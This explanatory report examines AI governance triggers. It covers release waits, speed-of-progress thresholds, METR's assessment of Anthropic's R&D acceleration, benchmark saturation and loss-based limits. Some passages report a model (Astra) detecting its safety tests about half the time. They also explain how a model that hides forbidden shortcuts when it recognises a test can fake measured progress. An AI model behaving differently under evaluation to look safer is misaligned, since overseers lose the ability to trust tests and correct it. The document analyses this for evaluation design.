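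Embedding outside evaluators in the company is another of Amodei's five principles, and they could check the logs of which jobs used the new model. thezvi doubts that this is working fully yet. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but without the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. These logs would be easier to share than research methods, since a reviewer needs to know only which model ran, when, and for which project.

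Waiting also burdens some companies more than others. techtrenches.dev argues that a newly listed company that raised $81 billion can carry the overhead much more easily than a smaller laboratory trying to catch up. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small developers but not one about to reach the frontier.

80,000 Hours notes that every week a leading company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. Companies do sometimes pause despite this pressure. The same account describes OpenAI pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI then released Astra although outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe, in part because the model detected their tests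 about half the time.

A longer wait would not have settled that doubt without better tests. Amodei also proposes that the law block training or release when safety has not kept up with capabilities. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei opposes a stop because he thinks that authoritarian states would build the technology first and that companies can build it safely if they slow down enough.

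## Can a rule be triggered by the speed of progress?

Amodei's proposed wait would follow every significantly better model, however quickly such models arrive. Companies have also written rules that depend on the pace of progress. Under these rules, a company takes on extra duties once its progress reaches some multiple of a stated historical rate. These rules also reflect a worry about recursive self-improvement.

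### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a numerical threshold for the speed of progress. The company estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable model had grown about 35× a year on average from early 2018 to early 2024. It would reach the threshold if it observed or projected two years of that growth within one year. That is 35 × 35, or 1,225×, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000×.

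OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

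Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a level for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It doesn't specify how much faster or over what period, so the company would have to decide both when judging whether AI had reached that level.

| Policy | Historical rate | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 2018–2024 average, about 35× effective compute a year | Two years' growth in one, about 1,000× |
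| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical") | Progress in 2024 | A generation in a fifth of the time, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Historical rates" | Substantially faster |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Twice as fast, plausibly because of AI |

If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, a company working at double speed would need ten weeks. OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the 2024 speed, or four weeks.

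### How much depends on the baseline

Anthropic's 35× figure looks high compared with current estimates. If training compute grew 4× to 5× a year, a total of 35× means algorithmic efficiency improved seven- to ninefold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold, and several well-known estimates are close to threefold.

The table shows the trigger recomputed from lower rates. Each of the first three rates is growth in training compute multiplied by an efficiency rate, the lowest being Patel and Han's 1.9×. The last column shows how much faster than its baseline a company would have to progress to reach the original 1,000× figure.

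| Assumed growth in effective compute | Two years' growth in one | Speed-up needed to reach 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6× a year (4.5 × 1.9) | 73× | 3.2 times |
| 13.5× a year (4.5 × 3) | 182× | 2.7 times |
| 30× a year (5 × 6) | 900× | 2.0 times |
| 35× a year (Anthropic, 2024) | 1,225× | 1.9 times |

If the true historical rate was 13.5× a year, a company whose progress doubled in speed would reach 182× in a year and could correctly report that it was below the 1,000× threshold. A trigger can also be too low. If the true rate was 35× and the company had set its trigger at 182×, it would reach the trigger at only about 1.5 times its old speed.

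Stating the trigger as a ratio, with no fixed multiple, avoids part of this problem, and Anthropic has moved that way. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the version of Anthropic's threshold in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

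Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline keeps a slow period from lowering the threshold. If progress in the fastest sustained period was 1.3 times the average rate, a rule triggered by a doubling would require progress at 2.6 times the average. Somebody still has to decide which period counts as sustained and when AI began to contribute much.

### Faster research or faster researchers?

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's threshold referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which capabilities improve or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic acknowledged the ambiguity when it reworded the threshold in April. The two differ greatly, because researchers' work is only one of the things that improve capabilities.

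Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, explains the gap in two steps. The first concerns training compute. Suppose compute grows by a factor of c a year and efficiency by a factor of e. If effective compute is to grow twice as fast on a logarithmic scale while compute grows as before, efficiency has to make up the whole difference:

required speed-up in efficiency = 2 + ln c / ln e

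With c = 4.5, efficiency has to improve 2.8 times as fast as before if e = 6, and 3.4 times as fast if e = 3. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

Her second step concerns experiments, which need compute as well as people. In a simple economic model that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, research output grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times in efficiency takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra adds that faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. She estimates that the increase in labour needed today is perhaps 10 times, but stresses that the figure could be much higher or lower.

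Anthropic might have crossed its threshold by the summer if the measure had been researchers' productivity. The company had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, inferred from that figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this inference, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

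### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An outsider can't measure a company's rate of progress from its public releases alone, so Anthropic invited METR to look at internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

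METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, past efficiency figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and training compute by domain. It also saw headcounts, records of code changes, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model, and held about 15 interviews. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from these records and did not ask to use the unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

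METR's main conclusion was that by October 2026 Anthropic had probably doubled its pace of improvement compared with March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team, but not all, held this view.

The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI benchmark index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025, using data that, according to The Indian Express, included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Because METR compared slopes on a score, "twice as fast" here means gaining two years' worth of points, at the earlier rate, in one year.

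That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers in the fit, the speed-up was 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities because the company tuned them less to benchmarks, or that Anthropic may have been behind and was catching up.

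The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related objection, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers the strongest she has seen. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump leaves progress about 1.4 times as fast. METR thought a lasting change more plausible after it included the newer unreleased models. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. He may well be right, but readers would then have to accept the conclusion based on evidence they can't see. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

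### Is AI the cause?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share.

Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold can depend on how much of the speed-up is due to AI. If progress is exactly twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the rate to 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic would then be at its threshold if the whole increase counts, but below it if only AI's part does. With METR's 1.9 instead of 2, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. In Cotra's paraphrase, the policy requires AI to be a plausible cause of the overall speed-up, which suggests that the whole increase counts.

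Interviews support a large role for AI but can't show how large. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try many more ideas. In informal Slack emoji polls, staff using the strongest internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, which is close to Cotra's figure of 10 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even an experiment that takes only an afternoon to prepare may still wait weeks for chips.

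METR found that AI was mostly assisting researchers and not yet making major contributions to model training on its own. It saw no bottleneck in compute, data or ideas that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. However, METR had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it had little confidence in its latest view.

### What Anthropic removed

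Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and the details behind the forecasts and bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and where its findings depended on the redacted material. The full report METR submitted was about 100 pages long, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

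METR wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

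His argument is serious, but it applies to publishing the figures, not to reporting them to a regulator that keeps them confidential. The EU's notification system already works that way for training compute. thezvi backs a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

### From "not yet" to "met"

METR had already criticized Anthropic's reporting on this subject in the spring, when it reviewed the February Risk Report (METR, 2026). In that report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR reported six months later.

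Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

The private version, which METR saw, expressed more doubt. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

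METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), however, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

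Describing 1.97 as "less than two" was defensible, but it gave readers a wrong idea of how close the threshold was. The uncertainty in these estimates is dozens of times larger than the 0.03 that separated Anthropic from its limit. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, whether a company must act depends on who bears the burden of proof. A rule that requires action unless the company can rule out a doubling would have required it here, while a rule that requires action only when the company is confident of a doubling would not. The burden of proof should be settled in advance, and because the trigger is meant as an early warning, the first rule is better.

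In early November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment, published on 5 November, as showing that the company already had. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on both what it expected from future models and how fast it was progressing overall. This was 88 days after the August report, enough time at twice the old speed for nearly six months of progress at the old rate.

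The consequences are mild so far. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the February version, in which crossing the automated-research threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims that the company calls ambitious but achievable. For chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, Anthropic promises to keep specific protections in place whatever its competitors do. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had planned to have much stronger security and close monitoring of its internal AI development by this point. When it declared the threshold met, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

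### What a speed trigger needs

A trigger based on speed compares results, so it works whether progress comes from more chips, better data or reinforcement learning. Even if Anthropic trained every model below 10^26 FLOP, the comparison would still detect a speed-up. It would also need no revision when chips get cheaper, an advantage over the compute thresholds in the state laws.

The drawback of such a rule is that it depends on developers' internal data. thezvi points out that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9 and made that argument hard to defend. A regulator relying on released models would therefore have seen the change late or missed it.

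The baseline also has to stay fixed. If progress gets 1.5 times faster every year, a twofold trigger measured against the previous year never applies. Compared with a fixed starting year, progress is 2.25 times as fast after two years and 3.4 times after three. But once a company crosses the threshold, it stays above it unless progress slows, so a rule meant to respond to further acceleration also needs higher thresholds, such as four or eight times the starting rate.

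Some companies have no usable baseline. A developer founded in 2024 has hardly any history from before AI began to help with research, and a developer catching up with the leaders may move very fast for ordinary reasons. An industry-wide baseline would make up for the missing history, but the choice of baseline could change the answer considerably. METR's result was 1.9 for Anthropic alone and 1.4 with all developers.

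A trigger that waits for observed results also comes late. If progress suddenly doubles and a company looks at its average over the past 12 months, it sees 1.5 times the old rate after six months and a full doubling only after a year. OpenAI's Critical level is slower still in one respect, because three months at five times the 2024 pace contain 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The obvious remedy is to include expected progress, as Anthropic does, and its November declaration relied partly on such expectations. But expectations are easier to slant than measurements, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when it made this forecast.

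The outside judge is therefore important, but METR's independence had limits. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety work. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

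METR has better terms under a separate arrangement. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. Under these terms, METR could probably publish more of the evidence behind an acceleration estimate, although Anthropic might still redact efficiency figures as architectural details.

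Each of these choices would matter more if the trigger were written into law. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, separate from its own scaling policy, and worries that companies will prepare one document for the law and follow another in practice. A legal rule would have to specify the index, the baseline period and who does the calculation, or a company could comply by choosing them in its own favor.

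### AI's share of the research

Anthropic has also begun to publish a more direct measure, the share of its research that AI does. According to Rodriguez, early in 2026 Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter, with people still supervising. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems.

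The share of work that AI completes is easier to understand than an index, but converting it into a speed requires an assumption about how people use the time they save. If Claude completes a share s of the old workload and people put all their time into the rest, output per researcher rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). A share of one quarter gives a factor of 1.33, and Cotra's estimate of 10 would require a share of 90%. So if her estimate is roughly right, most of the gain must come from AI helping people with the other three quarters, which fits METR's finding that AI mainly assists people.

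The share alone can also mislead. If Claude runs thousands of cheap experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, its share rises while research may hardly speed up. A small share could also have a large effect if the tasks it covers were the ones holding everybody up. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from a few months of Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly automate it by the end of that year.

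These measures would be more useful if Anthropic fixed the list of tasks, weighted each by the time people used to spend on it, and reported at set dates. After the February report, METR similarly asked for larger staff surveys, more detailed answer options, and indicators that change before a speed-up is complete. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, along with its position relative to the scaling policy and new security measures.

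## What happens when the tests can no longer tell models apart?

Speed triggers, safety margins and capability thresholds all rely on tests that give a better model a higher score. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its maximum that further improvement hardly changes their scores. Flat scores could then mean that progress has stalled or that the test can no longer measure it. The real maximum can be well below 100%, as OpenAI found with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

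### A test with a hidden ceiling

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of each problem and the code from before it was fixed. It passes if its fix satisfies automated tests that it cannot see. OpenAI made the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and leaving out the faulty ones.

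The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). The most common fault was that the tests required details missing from the problem description. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

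Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, less than three points above the leader's score.

The answers had also leaked, because the projects are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is 6.2% of the set and slightly more than the six-month gain. When scores are this close to the ceiling, a higher score may show only that a model has memorized more of the answers.

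OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older test "Flawed". A law that named SWE-bench Verified when the test came out would have needed amending after 18 months, and again before the end of 2026 if it had then switched to SWE-Bench Pro.

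### When the tasks are too short

METR can find a model's 50% time horizon only if its suite includes tasks that the model fails, as Lee explains. METR enlarged the suite in January, but in its February progress report it already called the suite nearly saturated (METR, 2026).

In May, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it used. If a rule had applied to models with a horizon above 40 hours, nobody could have determined whether it covered this model.

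In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the alarm over the result was misplaced and that the suite still had plenty of headroom at success thresholds of 80% or 95%. Naam gives the same model a horizon of about 4 hours at 80%, well within the range the tasks could measure. A stricter pass mark is therefore an easy way to extend a test's life, but it has limits. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that broken tasks would distort the result more. A model that succeeds 99% of the time fails about two tasks in a suite of 228, so two faulty tasks could double its apparent failure rate.

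### METR's harder tasks and new measures

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's results on harder tasks in November. These tasks let METR measure the leading public models again, with estimates of up to 27 hours on tasks where a program can check the answer. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

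METR also added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an MIT Technology Review article, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs clearly useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change but said researchers need to do much more of this work. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

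METR has also proposed a measure with no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on the public competition to train NanoGPT faster. From interviews and an AI model's estimates, it estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each. Their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while apparent gains from two older models turned out to be noise.

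This measure can keep rising as long as the task allows further improvement. Its weak point is the estimate of human cost, which METR considers very uncertain because contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

The time horizon also depends on uncertain estimates of human effort. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the calculation with the uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also holds for the new tasks, the true value of a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A rule that compares a model with its predecessors on the same tasks is therefore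 more reliable than one that sets a fixed horizon in hours.

Comparisons have a weakness too, because equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if underlying progress had been steady, it would have appeared to speed up as models passed through the easy stretch.

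### Joining an old test to a new one

When a test wears out, its replacement starts with no history. The ECI, Epoch AI's benchmark index, deals with this through item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on the model's ability, θ, minus the task's difficulty, b:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

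If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A one-point advantage raises it to 73%, a two-point advantage to 88%. The ECI also allows scores to rise more steeply with ability on some benchmarks than on others, but the principle is the same. Rearranging the formula gives ability minus difficulty directly from a score p:

θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose that model X took only an old test, model Z took only a new one, and model Y took both. The scale needs a starting point, so let the old test have difficulty 0. Model X scores 50% on the old test, so its ability is also 0. Y scores 88%, which gives it an ability of 2. On the new test Y scores 27%, which puts that test's difficulty one point above Y's ability, at 3. Z scores 73% on the new test, which puts its ability one point above the test's difficulty, at 4.

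| Model | Old test (difficulty 0) | New test (difficulty 3) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 5% (predicted) | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | 98% (predicted) | 73% | 4 |

The method places X and Z on one scale although they never took the same test. It also shows how saturated the old test is. A model with an ability of 5 would beat Z by 15 points on the new test, 88% to 73%, but by only about one point on the old one.

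Everything in the example depends on model Y. If Y had seen leaked answers to the old test and scored 95% instead of 88%, its ability would come out as 3, the new test's difficulty as 4 and Z's ability as 5. Every model that took only the new test would gain a point from Y's leak. Using several shared models would average out random errors but not the effect of leaks, because leaks push all their scores up.

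Saturation in the shared test causes a similar problem. On a test of 100 questions, two extra correct answers raise a model's estimated ability by 0.2 if its score goes from 88 to 90, but by 1.1 if it goes from 97 to 99. Two lucky answers by a linking model near the top would therefore shift every newer model's estimate by more than the gap between Z and its next rival. Testers need to run the new test while several models still score in the middle of the old one, so they have to build it before anyone urgently needs it.

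The basic formula also assumes that a strong enough model can reach 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, even a perfect model would have scored only about 84% without memorising the answers, so the formula could not have put its ability more than 1.6 points above the test's difficulty. An index that kept such a test would understate the newest models' abilities, unless leaked answers raised their scores.

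Measuring ability with a single number also requires assuming that models improve at about the same pace in every subject. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where software can check answers. If an index replaces old general tests with mostly coding ones, its scores can start rising faster because the mix of tests has changed. A regulator whose rules are triggered by how fast an index rises would have to recalculate earlier scores using the new tests, for the old models that can still be run.

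### Models that recognise a test

A test with plenty of room for scores to rise can still mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Outside testers of OpenAI's Astra ran into this problem. The concern is greatest for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model follows its instructions when nobody seems to be watching.

Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of ordinary jobs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the testers measure a rate of 5%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises nine tests in ten, they measure 1%. The measured rate has fallen fivefold, and a company could honestly report that as progress, even though both models take shortcuts equally often in ordinary jobs.

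Testers can look for mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning, but they will miss cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found explicit mentions at a rate of 1.1%, compared with 6.5% for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. Usually only the developer can look inside the model, so an outside evaluator would need much better access to make the same check. Evaluators can also build tests from records of real work, which makes the tests harder for the model to recognize, and compare the results with incidents in ordinary use.

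### One good attempt

An average score can hide how often a model fails on a question that it can answer. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each test question correctly on a single try. Judged by its score alone, the test looks saturated. If the testers instead require five correct answers in a row, and errors on each try are independent, the model passes only 86% of the questions. A model with a 99% chance would pass 95%, so a two-point gap between the models becomes nine points.

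The drop would be smaller in practice because errors tend to cluster, with a model getting some questions wrong every time. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user can learn to avoid the tasks it always fails, but the mixed ones are harder to plan around.

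Reliability matters more as models take on longer jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time. But requiring consistency would be the wrong standard for dangerous capabilities. Even a low success rate may be too high, because someone trying to break into a network can make many attempts and needs only one to work.

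Test scores can be far from results in everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR's 27-hour figure also describes roughly even odds of success, but on tasks about nine times as long. For 80% success, Naam estimates a real-task length of around nine minutes inside Google and an adjusted 16 minutes inside OpenAI.

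The gap does not make METR's figures wrong, because its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. METR measures them by the time a newcomer would need, while OpenAI's researchers know their projects well. But anyone who takes a 27-hour horizon to mean that the model can do 27-hour jobs at work will overestimate it. A rule should state which kind of measurement it requires.

### What to put in the rule

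The AI Act names no specific benchmark. Under Article 51, regulators judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities using suitable technical methods, including indicators and benchmarks. The European Commission can supplement these by delegated act. Annex XIII lists benchmarks among the criteria for designating individual models, along with properties such as autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks. This wording has held up better than a list of tests would have. It still leaves a gap, because a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and dozens of models do that on a saturated test.

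In October 2025 the European Commission published six studies by outside experts that could help fill that gap. Besides the study on compute, they include a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities, a study of how safety benchmarks can help to evaluate systemic risk, and a framework for deciding from a modified model's behaviour whether it counts as a new one. The framework could catch a change like the one from DeepSeek's V3 to R1, which used too little compute to meet the one-third threshold. It would need tests on which models still score well below the maximum, because even a large improvement might add only one point to a score that is already near the top.

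A rule should therefore specify the property to be measured and the conditions of measurement. "The length of software task that the model completes four times out of five without human help" would still apply after a change of test suite, unlike "a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified". Changing the suite still changes the measurement a little. METR accepted such a shift when it enlarged its own suite, and wrote that the experience showed the importance of defining which tasks a score should represent. The rule could require running several models on both the old and the new tests.

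The rule should also fix the headroom that a test must have and a date for reviewing it, and these two belong together. A suite has to contain tasks at least as long as the horizon that models will have reached by the next review. Starting from 27 hours, the two doubling times that METR has measured give these minimum lengths:

| Time to next review | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
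|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 49 hours | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 89 hours | 272 hours |

Long tasks are expensive to calibrate. If three people each attempted thirty 86-hour tasks, they would work 7,740 hours, which would cost about $1.2 million at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for NanoGPT. At 272 hours a task, the cost would be about $3.7 million. A regulator that reviews its tests every six months can put off paying for the longest tasks until it knows whether progress has been fast enough to require them.

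Models will sometimes still exceed what the tests can measure before the review, so the rule also needs a default. If the best available result is "at least 16 hours" and the threshold is 40, the developer should have to treat the threshold as crossed until someone can put an upper bound on the model's ability. That default would burden the companies with the strongest models, giving them a good reason to help pay for harder tests. Those companies should not write the tests alone, because a developer that knows the questions can train its models to answer them.

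Guidance can cover the rest, including which benchmarks to use, how many attempts to allow, and which tools and instructions the model gets. An agency can replace a broken test in its guidance within weeks, whereas a delegated act takes five to eight months. The agency can also keep the questions out of the published document. Questions printed in an annex to a law would probably end up in the next model's training data, and OpenAI recommends privately written tests to avoid this problem.

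## Could developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss?

Pretraining loss can be measured on any text the model has not seen, so nobody has to write test questions. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

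Pachocki's one example of a milestone, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors, usually other models, read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour.

Kaplan reads the proposal as a promise each developer would make for itself, so it could start without a treaty. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Pachocki hopes for an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies what developers must achieve before they pass it, with further limits to follow. Free Press Journal reports that he also wants shared norms for testing such models before their first use, because he expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models get better at noticing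 tests.

Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters. OpenAI has mainly proposed a unit that developers could use in an agreement.

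### Loss, perplexity and the published levels

Take a test text of N tokens, and let p₁ be the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. Then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity expresses a model's loss as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

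| Level | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but "transformative" |

These differences look tiny because loss is an average per token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a gap of 0.06 adds up to 6, and e^6 is about 400. So a model with a loss of 0.70 would typically assign the true passage about 400 times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.76 would.

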